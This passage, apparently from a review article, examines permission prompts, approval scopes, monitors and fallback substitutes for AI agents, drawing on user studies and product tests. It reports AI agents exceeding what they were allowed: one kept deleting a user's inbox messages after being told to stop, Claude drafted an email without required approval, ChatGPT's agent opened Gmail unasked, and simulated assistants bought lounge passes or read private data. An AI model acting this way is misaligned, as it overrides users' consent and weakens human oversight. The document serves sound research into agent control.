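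Finally, the user's answer has to come in time. If a script deletes branches one by one, the gate must prompt the user before the first deletion, since a prompt halfway through can save only the remaining branches. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan points out that such an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

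### How approvals get wider

An approval that meets all four conditions covers one action, and users soon tire of being asked about every action. Most systems therefore let them apply one answer to several actions.

| What the user grants | Branch example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Delete these four branches now | Nothing beyond those four |
| A session | Delete merged branches in this project until the session ends | Seeing each branch before the agent deletes it |
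| A standing rule | Always allow the deletion of merged branches | Also the choice of when, and for which task |
| A whole tool | Always allow Git commands | Any check on what the command does |

Many "always allow" buttons work as the last row describes. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent email a product brochure and clicks "Always Allow". The agent can now send any attachment to anyone. Limiting the approval to one project may not help much. If the user always allows a file-search tool in the sales project, the agent can still use it there to search the whole home directory.

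A session grant can be narrower. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-on skills, "Allow this session" copies the limits of the original policy entry into the new grant, so the user gets fewer prompts without giving the agent access to more files or services. The evaluation did not include user confirmation, so how people would use the button is untested.

Yan tested standing rules on people without a software background. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Over a simulated day of 18 actions, they faced an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved every action. Most of the reduction came from five actions that fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The rules settled only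 about two actions per person without a prompt.

Rules can also authorise too much. A user may allow an agent to delete messages in general without having asked it to delete a particular one. In Yan's study, 15 actions that went beyond the user's request ran under "allow" rules, and participants approved another 133 such actions when asked.

Some systems ask for confirmation of certain actions even after the user has given broad approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, asks before the agent submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. It also asks before the agent writes outside the user's project folders, because a change to the agent's configuration could alter its permissions. The user can remove both checks by choosing an "autopilot" setting.

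Revoking a permission can be harder than granting it. In *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, two permissions may overlap. If a user has allowed access to October's calendar and later to the whole year's, removing one permission may leave October accessible through the other.

### How ConLeash limits the reuse of an approval

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues built, reuses an approval only for calls that stay within its bounds. It sits between the agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to outside services. It works as follows:

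1. The user can write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. A language model translates each one into a formal rule that no later approval can override.
2. When the agent makes a call, a language model summarises it as φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩. These stand for where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it, such as reading or deleting.
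3. A logic program compares φ with each earlier approval φ′. The approval covers the call only if every part fits inside it: lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′. For example, permission for a folder covers a file in it, but permission to read does not cover deleting.
4. ConLeash blocks a call that breaks a prohibition and runs one that an earlier approval covers. It asks the user about anything else, including calls on which the closest rules disagree.
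5. The prompt offers answers of different widths, such as this file, its folder or the whole project. ConLeash saves the user's choice as a rule for later calls.

It also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next. If the agent compresses a confidential file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive.

Two branches on the same server would have the same four-part summary, so ConLeash would have to rely on a name pattern that the user chose. If the user had allowed the agent to delete branches matching "test-*", ConLeash would prompt again for "release-2" but would let the agent delete a colleague's "test-login" without asking. ConLeash keeps a grant within its stated scope, but the user no longer sees each effect inside it. Grants also have no time limit, because the rule language can't express "allow for today".

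On a benchmark of 3,538 steps, ConLeash made the expected decision 98.2% of the time. Li and colleagues generated the expected decisions by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score mainly measures how reliably the software applies its rules. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary crossing, they found 291 calls that crossed one, of which ConLeash detected 278 and auto mode stopped 6. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. Li and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

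ConLeash's user study had 16 participants, in sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with ConLeash's prompts and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. With ConLeash, 46.3% of decisions were lasting grants within a stated boundary, while with the ordinary buttons 13.3% were lasting grants for a whole tool. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt under ConLeash, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. In three further tasks, participants wrote prohibitions for a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

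The study was small, and one of its authors moderated every session by video call, which may have made the answers more favorable. The six comparison tasks replayed recorded calls, so participants' own files were not at risk. The main results also concern how people grant permission and which system they like. A new prompt at the boundary protects only users who read it, and 3 of the 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully.

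### Permissions in 21 proposals and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users shape an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner started from influential papers, followed the citations to a pool of 30 and excluded nine that did not fit. They classified each system by how users state a policy, how the software turns it into internal rules and how it enforces those rules.

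Twelve of the systems try to reduce the user's effort, and five of those predict a policy from context instead of asking for one. Eleven base their rules on formal methods. Twelve have deterministic enforcement, which for Michael and Roesner means automated checks without AI or decisions by the user. No system combines all three features. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

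Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They could observe the products only from outside. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but under that setting Claude should have asked first.

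Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it.

ChatGPT's agent mode reportedly gave users no way to set permissions for the remote browser or to approve or deny its actions. The agent opened Gmail without asking permission, although the same step required it elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says the agent requests permission before "actions of consequence". Both accounts may be accurate, since opening a mailbox may not count as consequential. But in that case users are prompted only for actions that OpenAI or its model classifies as consequential, and they can't choose to be prompted for others.

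### When browser agents ask before buying or sending

OpenAI's policy is to ask the user before making a purchase or sending an email. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the company has also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a similar confirmation step for consequential actions on websites, and advises users to avoid sites that require a sign-in or payment.

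The cloud browser can now sign in to accounts. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that a separate model checks for phishing and the user can inspect the address before typing the password into a form. This confirmation is well designed because the user can see where the password will go. It covers only the sign-in, so a later purchase from the same account needs separate approval.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Manually approve" mode, in which the agent pauses before each action. The side panel defaults to "Automatically approve". In that mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. It also asks before opening financial sites. One version of the permissions guide lists purchases, new accounts and permanent file deletion as prohibited, so approving a plan would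 not let Claude buy anything.

These documents are clearest about purchases. Phrases like "when something needs your approval" don't specify whether less obvious actions, such as posting a comment or submitting a form, need approval, so users have to find out by experience.

### Is a predicted approval as good as a real one?

The agent could also predict the user's answer instead of asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They showed 205 people scenarios in which an assistant needed data for a task, such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

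The predictor combined a language model, which received the person's earlier choices, with a system that looked for people who had chosen similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always said yes would have been right about 69% of the time, the share of decisions in the test that were grants. Without the person's earlier choices, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%.

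The argument for treating such a prediction as an approval has three premises: asking matters only because it reveals what the user wants, those wants stay much the same from one case to the next, and a model can learn them well enough to match the user's own answers.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that users' preferences are stable. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants were willing to share either everything or nothing. In shopping, finance and travel, where a mistake can cost more, only 32% to 44% were that consistent.

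The predictor was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld data that people would have shared. But people's own answers are an imperfect standard, since participants who wrongly believed that a task needed some data shared it 78% of the time. A predictor could make mistakes and still do as well as people, although one trained on their answers will learn their mistakes too.

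The hardest premise to defend is that asking users only reveals their preferences. An assistant who can reliably predict that a manager will sign every expense claim still may not sign for the manager. Being asked gives the manager a chance to look at this claim and refuse it. Similarly, a user who approved nine branch deletions might refuse the tenth because that branch holds a colleague's unfinished work, and a system could not predict this refusal from the earlier approvals. Michael and Roesner object for a related reason to systems that extend one decision to all future circumstances.

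Wang, Li and Tian argue that intent can only come from the user, and that no model can supply context the user never gave. They also say that none of the 21 production systems they examined checks actions against an intent inferred from the user's prompt. This is weaker evidence, because auto mode's classifier does much the same thing when it looks for authorisation in the user's messages.

A user can authorise an agent to act on predictions of what they would approve, for example by telling it to share whatever they would normally share with a music service. The agent is then applying a standing rule, and its authority extends only to what that rule covers. The user gives up little by allowing this for music preferences, but if the rule covers branch deletions, the agent could irreversibly destroy work on a branch whose name the user never saw.

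Wu and colleagues favour a mixed system, in which the assistant decides high-confidence cases and the user decides the rest. However, they scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. That excluded a little over half of all answers, in which participants decided only the current case and wanted to be asked again next time.

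## How well people catch bad actions when asked

Asking users to confirm tool calls protects them only if they refuse the bad ones. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people do this. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. In Yan's, people who had to approve every action stopped about three in five of the actions that went beyond their request.

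### Warnings and automation before AI agents

In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how an operator becomes a supervisor when a machine takes over routine work, and loses the practice needed to step in when the machine fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) summarise later research showing that people monitor a reliable system less, and find it harder to tell what the system is doing once they are no longer directly involved. People are also prone to automation bias, accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for their own evidence.

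Research on security warnings found similar problems. Yan cites a 2012 study of Android phones as evidence that people overlook or misunderstand the permissions apps request. Other studies concluded that a warning helps non-experts decide only if it matches how they picture the danger.

An agent's confirmation prompt warns the user of a risk, but it also acts as a recommendation to approve the call, because the agent has just proposed it. A user who gets dozens of these prompts in an afternoon, as may happen, is likely to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

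### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

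Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. Letting the testers decide on the 937 commands that auto mode flagged would have been much worse, because they would have approved 800 of them if they had answered as they did here. People might look harder at a prompt if they knew that a detector had flagged the command, although Yan's results give little support for this.

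With so many testers, the 13.6% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 16%. It is less certain that it applies to people at work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. They may have approved deletions in somebody else's test environment that they would refuse on a company server. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not by enough to offset this.

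Each tester saw only one planted command. This is realistic, since dangerous calls are rare in ordinary use, but it limits the kinds of danger the experiment could cover. The command also replaced whatever the agent had actually proposed, so it may have been unrelated to the task. That would make it easier to catch for a classifier that searches the user's messages for authorisation, because there would be none. The same classifier missed most of the unauthorised actions it judged in the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote. Nobody answered prompts in their test, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

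Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative, in the post that announced the product as the new default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes biased counting less likely, but Anthropic decided what to publish. The published results cover only the dangerous commands, not how often the testers and the classifier refused routine calls in the same sessions. A gate that refused every call would have scored 100%. Excessive refusal is unlikely to explain auto mode's 89%, because its false positive rate on real traffic is low, but a rate from the same sessions would have been better evidence.

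Willison accepted this result more readily than the one on prompt injection. He thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the commands through. The gap between people and auto mode is wide enough that the objections above don't overturn the result. Even if people at work were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

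### How attention changes with repetition

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce this result, but the comparison is between different people. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment could not track how one person's attention changed over a session. The 5% comes from testers who had already received at least 50 prompts, and they may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when the command appeared, or how many testers met it late.

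Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, and others may not have understood what they were reading. On these figures, giving users a rest every 50 prompts could at best bring the share who refuse the command back to about 17%.

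In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline over months. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on individual lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Over the same period, approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

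Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because a reviewer who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. The drop in comments is weak evidence of less careful inspection, since better code would also lead to more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on. The code may have improved, because all four of the main agents received updates during the period and reviewers may have learned to give them better instructions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it did.

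### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in an August post that they approved 97%. It suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that tired users are approving calls carelessly when nearly all the calls are good. If 20 calls in 10,000 are bad, a user who read every prompt and never made a mistake would approve 99.8% of the calls, while a user who read nothing would approve 100%. Tiredness can't explain the approval rate of OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, described by Trębacz and colleagues, which approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve.

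Users' 3% rejection rate is not clear evidence that they review prompts carefully, either. In the same example, only 0.2% of calls are bad, so at least 14 of every 15 rejections would be of harmless calls. Many of those users may have wanted the agent to do something else.

A better measure of attention is the difference between how often people refuse bad calls and how often they refuse good ones. A user who refuses both at the same rate protects no better than chance. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. The comparison is rough because the people and prompts differed, but the rates are close enough to suggest that by then the content of the command had little influence on the answer.

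Users are much more likely to reject an agent's plan. They reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise other dialogues more closely. Some of the difference must arise because a plan proposes how to do the whole job, and a user can reject a safe one because they prefer another approach. Still, the figure shows that people don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them.

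Some users may be choosing to approve requests quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time and fatigue. A developer may correctly judge that the fortieth request to run the tests needs only a glance, but a glance may not be enough when a dangerous command looks much like the earlier requests. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Showing users fewer commands would not help them understand the ones they see.

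### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions adds some evidence from real use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company.

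An unrequested action with a severity of 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison has other problems besides users choosing their own mode. The sessions came only from people who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data. The scoring may also make manual approval look worse than it is. A user who knowingly approves a prompt to delete old database rows has consented to the deletion, but a grader looking for an explicit request could still class it as unrequested.

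The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of serious harm, with 7.2 cases per 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3 in manual mode, reversing the order. Nothing in particular suggests that the system flags sessions this way, but without the flagging rates nobody can work out how often either mode leads to harm, so the comparison would be weak evidence without the experiment.

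### Overreach in plain words

In Yan's study, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted out an inbox, got them to the airport and wrapped up their trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Yan preregistered the outcomes and methods of analysis.

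One group of 34 people approved or denied each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They were clearly responding to what the prompts said, since they refused overreach ten times as often as necessary actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

In a second group, of 44 participants, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Because the model had flagged every case, this figure, too, measures how well people catch bad actions. If the gate had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, no overreach would have run, but three necessary actions would also have been blocked: the ride to the airport and two harmless deletions.

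This group had advantages over the first. They faced 10 prompts instead of 18, and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so getting a prompt was itself a hint. They still did no better. The difference between 53.9% and 59.6% is small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

Approval varied a lot between actions. The third column covers people who had set standing rules, and includes only the cases in which those rules led to a prompt.

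| Overreach action | Every action approved by hand | Automatic review first | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
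| Buy an airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In this study, an action is overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the user would welcome it. Most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, which is hard to call a failure of attention. Excluding that call, the first group blocked 68% of the overreach and the second 60%. About a third of the first group agreed to let the assistant read their private messages, which is harder to explain. Some may have liked the idea of a thorough assistant, and the messages were imaginary, so agreeing exposed nothing.

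### Standing rules that returned the decision to the user

The third group, of 35 people, worked under standing rules they had set before the day began. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After adjustment, this was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

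About four in five of the users' rules were "ask" rules, so users were asked to confirm most of the overreach actions. They approved 66.8% of the 199 they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked another 31.

The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the first group's 40%. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private data, for example, got no prompts about it, so the people still answering those prompts were probably more permissive. This explains only part of the gap, since 60% of all overreach actions, prompted or not, went ahead in the third group, against 40% in the first. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already done their checking, but Yan's data can't confirm or rule this out. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

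Some participants also approved things they had previously ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone what they would want an assistant to do in eight situations. In the third group, 56 of the prompts about overreach concerned a situation to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete case, or found it easier to refuse in principle than at the prompt.

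A "never" rule would have worked best for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and the task needed neither. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block nothing useful, which makes "ask" look like the cautious choice, but it led to approval about two times in three.

One weakness is that Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited more people for the third group (standing rules) alone. These later recruits make up 19 of the group's 35 members and might differ from the rest. They did not create the gap between the first and third groups, which was 25 points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) when Yan repeated the analysis with only the original sample. But that sample had 34, 44 and 16 people in its three groups. If participants were equally likely to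 be assigned to each group, a split that uneven would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. More people may have dropped out of the third group, which had an extra set-up step, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The length of Anthropic's sessions explains little of the difference between 14% and 60%, since its testers caught only about 17% of bad actions even early in a session.

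The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Yan's participants read a plain sentence such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas Anthropic's testers had to work out the effect from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. In one example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt gave more detail. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, though, so professional testers should have recognised most of them if they had read them. A plain sentence may help such testers because they take it in even when they are barely looking.

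Yan's participants also had no other task. Yan had told them that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and the whole session took about 11 minutes. The testers, by contrast, had come to do a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their work. Yan's participants had also been warned, in effect, what to look for, because five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for.

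Bad actions were far more common in Yan's study, at 7 in 18. Someone who has just refused to let an assistant read their bank records has a reason to look closely at the next request. An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some evidence for this. In it, 36 people worked through six short programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code failed its checks openly in some tasks and passed them with a hidden defect in others. When a hidden defect came straight after an open failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If it holds, a single success would be enough to undo the caution that a failure produces, and a developer whose agent is right hundreds of times in a row would have very little caution left.

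Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A developer in the middle of a long session is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, but has more to lose. Yan's figures are a better guide for someone who is occasionally asked, in ordinary language, whether to spend money or delete a file.

### Careful checking can fail too

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people who were trying to check the agent's work fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They were reviewing finished code, which allows far more time than a permission prompt does.

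In 65 of the 71 failures, the participant did some checking beyond the required test, but often the check could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. In 35 cases participants produced evidence of the defect, and in 5 of those they failed to recognise it.

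Participants seldom realized they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect in the study.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may account for some of this, but several said that learning that a solution had failed made them check more carefully. Users who approve tool calls rarely get this kind of feedback. If a bad call does damage that nobody notices for a week, the user may never connect the damage to the call they approved.

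People can also consider a question carefully and still take their answer from the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

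Both options were reasonable, so these people were not approving mistakes, and going along with the agent had little downside. But they were experts, and they had a real alternative. A user at a confirmation prompt usually has only the agent's proposal and must think of any objections alone.

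## Fallbacks: replacing a flagged call with a safer one

People approve many of the bad calls that reach them, so a designer may prefer a fallback, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

A fallback replaces a flagged call with a substitute chosen by the system's designer or written by a second model. For example, a designer might replace a command that deletes branches with one that lists them. Designers can test a fixed list of substitutes in advance, but a substitute written by a second model can't be tested this way, so the detector should examine it like any other call.

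| Type | Flagged call | Substitute | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Let everyone write to a folder | Let only the owner write to it | Access for a colleague |
| Read-only or dry run | Delete a project's untracked files | List the files the command would delete | The deletion |
| Draft instead of send | Email a customer | Save the email as a draft | Someone to send it |
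| Reversible deletion | Erase a folder | Move it to the trash | Disk space, or real erasure |
| Another tool | Read a file through the shell | Read it with a tool limited to the project | Files stored elsewhere |
| Return to a checkpoint | Upload data on an injected instruction | Restore an earlier saved state | Good work done since then |

A narrower call can sometimes complete the task. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent chose a full administrative role when it only needed to read billing data. A gate with a suitable rule could have granted a read-only billing role instead, since the narrower permission was in the request.

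Drafts and dry runs only postpone the risky step until someone returns to it, so they work like a confirmation prompt that the user can answer later. The user can at least see the finished email or the list of files before deciding. In an unattended run, though, the email may go unsent until morning.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of runtime enforcement is about what a monitor can guarantee by controlling which of a program's actions take effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that can only end the program. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen and whose violation no later action can repair. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. If a program reads a file, adds up some figures and tries to send the total, the monitor allows the first two steps and ends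 the program before the third.

A monitor of this kind can't make anything happen. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but if the seller stops, the customer gets nothing.

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker extended the monitor so that it can also insert its own actions and suppress an action while the program continues. A monitor that can do both, which they call an edit automaton, can replace one action with another.

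Suppose an agent locks a database table, writes to it twice and unlocks it. The policy allows one write per lock and requires the agent to release every lock. This example is adapted from Bauer and colleagues' example of a program that acquires a resource, uses it twice and releases it.

| The monitor can | Calls that run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only halt | lock, write | The table stays locked |
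| Suppress | lock, write, unlock | The second write is lost |
| Insert | lock, write, unlock, then halt | The table is free, but any later work is lost |
| Suppress and insert | lock, write, write to a separate copy, unlock | The second change is available for review |

Suppression works here only because the agent goes on to unlock the table. Bauer and colleagues prove that, under a strict definition of enforcement, the extra powers help only if the monitor has some information about which sequences the program can produce. If any action can follow any other, even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties. A language model is close to that case, since it may stop after one write or attempt ten. But the harness can detect the end of a run, because the model answers without a tool call, and can then insert a missing unlock. Bauer and colleagues propose something similar, with a stop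 signal or a timeout that triggers the monitor's cleanup.

Schneider had already considered replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and thought this was not materially different from halting. That is right when the policy only forbids actions. For example, a gate can keep secrets off the internet just by blocking the upload. A substitute is useful when the policy also requires something to happen, such as releasing a lock, or when the user wants the rest of the job done.

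### When two runs count as the same

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, used a looser definition. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program attempts and τ the sequence that takes effect. The monitor enforces a policy if:

- τ always obeys the policy (soundness);
- whenever σ already obeys the policy, τ is equivalent to σ (transparency).

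An edit automaton can hold actions back and release them later, so it can enforce more than safety properties, including some policies that a run may break for a while and then satisfy again.

A market example from Bauer and colleagues shows why the meaning of "equivalent" matters. A customer must pay for any apples taken, either before or after taking them. The monitor holds a payment until the customer takes the apples, then lets both actions through together. If the customer pays, browses and then takes the apples, the actions take effect in the order browse, take, pay. A shopkeeper would probably call the two runs equivalent, since the customer gets the same apples for the same money, but they would not count as equivalent if compared action by action.

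Ligatti and colleagues leave the definition of equivalence to each system, but open-ended requests rarely come with such a definition. Moving a folder to the trash is as good as deleting it for someone tidying a desktop, but not for someone erasing medical records. Whenever the detector flags a good call, the substitute has to do what the user wanted from the original, and the gate can't guarantee that without information about the user's purpose.

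If the call really is bad, the definition's requirements for the substitute are even weaker. The actions that run must obey the policy, but they don't have to be useful, so a proof that a fallback is safe doesn't show that it does the user's job.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses a separate model to rewrite risky plans. In a sample revision included in that model's instructions, a plan to heat an electronic device in a microwave becomes a plan to pick the device up and put it on a table. This avoids a fire, but it abandons the task and moves the device for no reason. An explanation to the user would have been more helpful.

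### Switching to a trusted controller

Control engineers have used fallbacks for decades. In the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs a machine such as an aircraft, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while there is still time to recover, so the complex controller can be wrong without causing a crash.

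Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes earlier work that generates shields automatically from formal safety properties. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a comparable safeguard for industrial controllers, which work in repeated scan cycles. After a violation, a monitor suppresses the controller's remaining actions in that cycle and inserts a safe sequence before the cycle ends.

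These designs depend on an exact description of what is unsafe and a substitute that is safe wherever the monitor might use it. Simplex and shielding also need a model of how the system responds to each action. Coding agents seldom have any of this. Whether a deletion is unsafe can depend on what the user meant by "old", and no simple, verified program can take over a half-finished rewrite of someone's code. But a coding agent can usually wait, unlike an aircraft in flight, so doing nothing is a reasonable fallback in many cases where a control engineer would need a second controller.

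### Predefined replacements in AgentSpec and AgentTrust

Like the older designs, the AgentSpec language lets rules replace an agent's action with a predefined one. It covers robots and self-driving cars as well as code. A driving rule, for example, could apply the brakes when an obstacle is too close.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, eliminated the hazardous actions in their robot tasks and made the cars comply fully with traffic law. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules, they prevented law-breaking in only five of eight driving scenarios, so the results depend on who writes the rules. These figures also don't separate replacing an action from stopping or asking the user, and stopping a robot would also eliminate its hazardous actions.

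*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a larger set of substitute commands for coding agents. Its SafeFix component has 37 rules that match dangerous commands and generate safer ones. If an agent tries to print a secret key, SafeFix suggests a command that only checks whether the key exists. If an agent is about to add a file of secrets to a shared Git repository, SafeFix suggests telling Git to ignore the file.

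SafeFix never runs its suggestions or changes the gate's verdict, so switching it off made no difference to verdict accuracy in Yang's tests. Those tests can't show whether the suggestions help agents finish their work.

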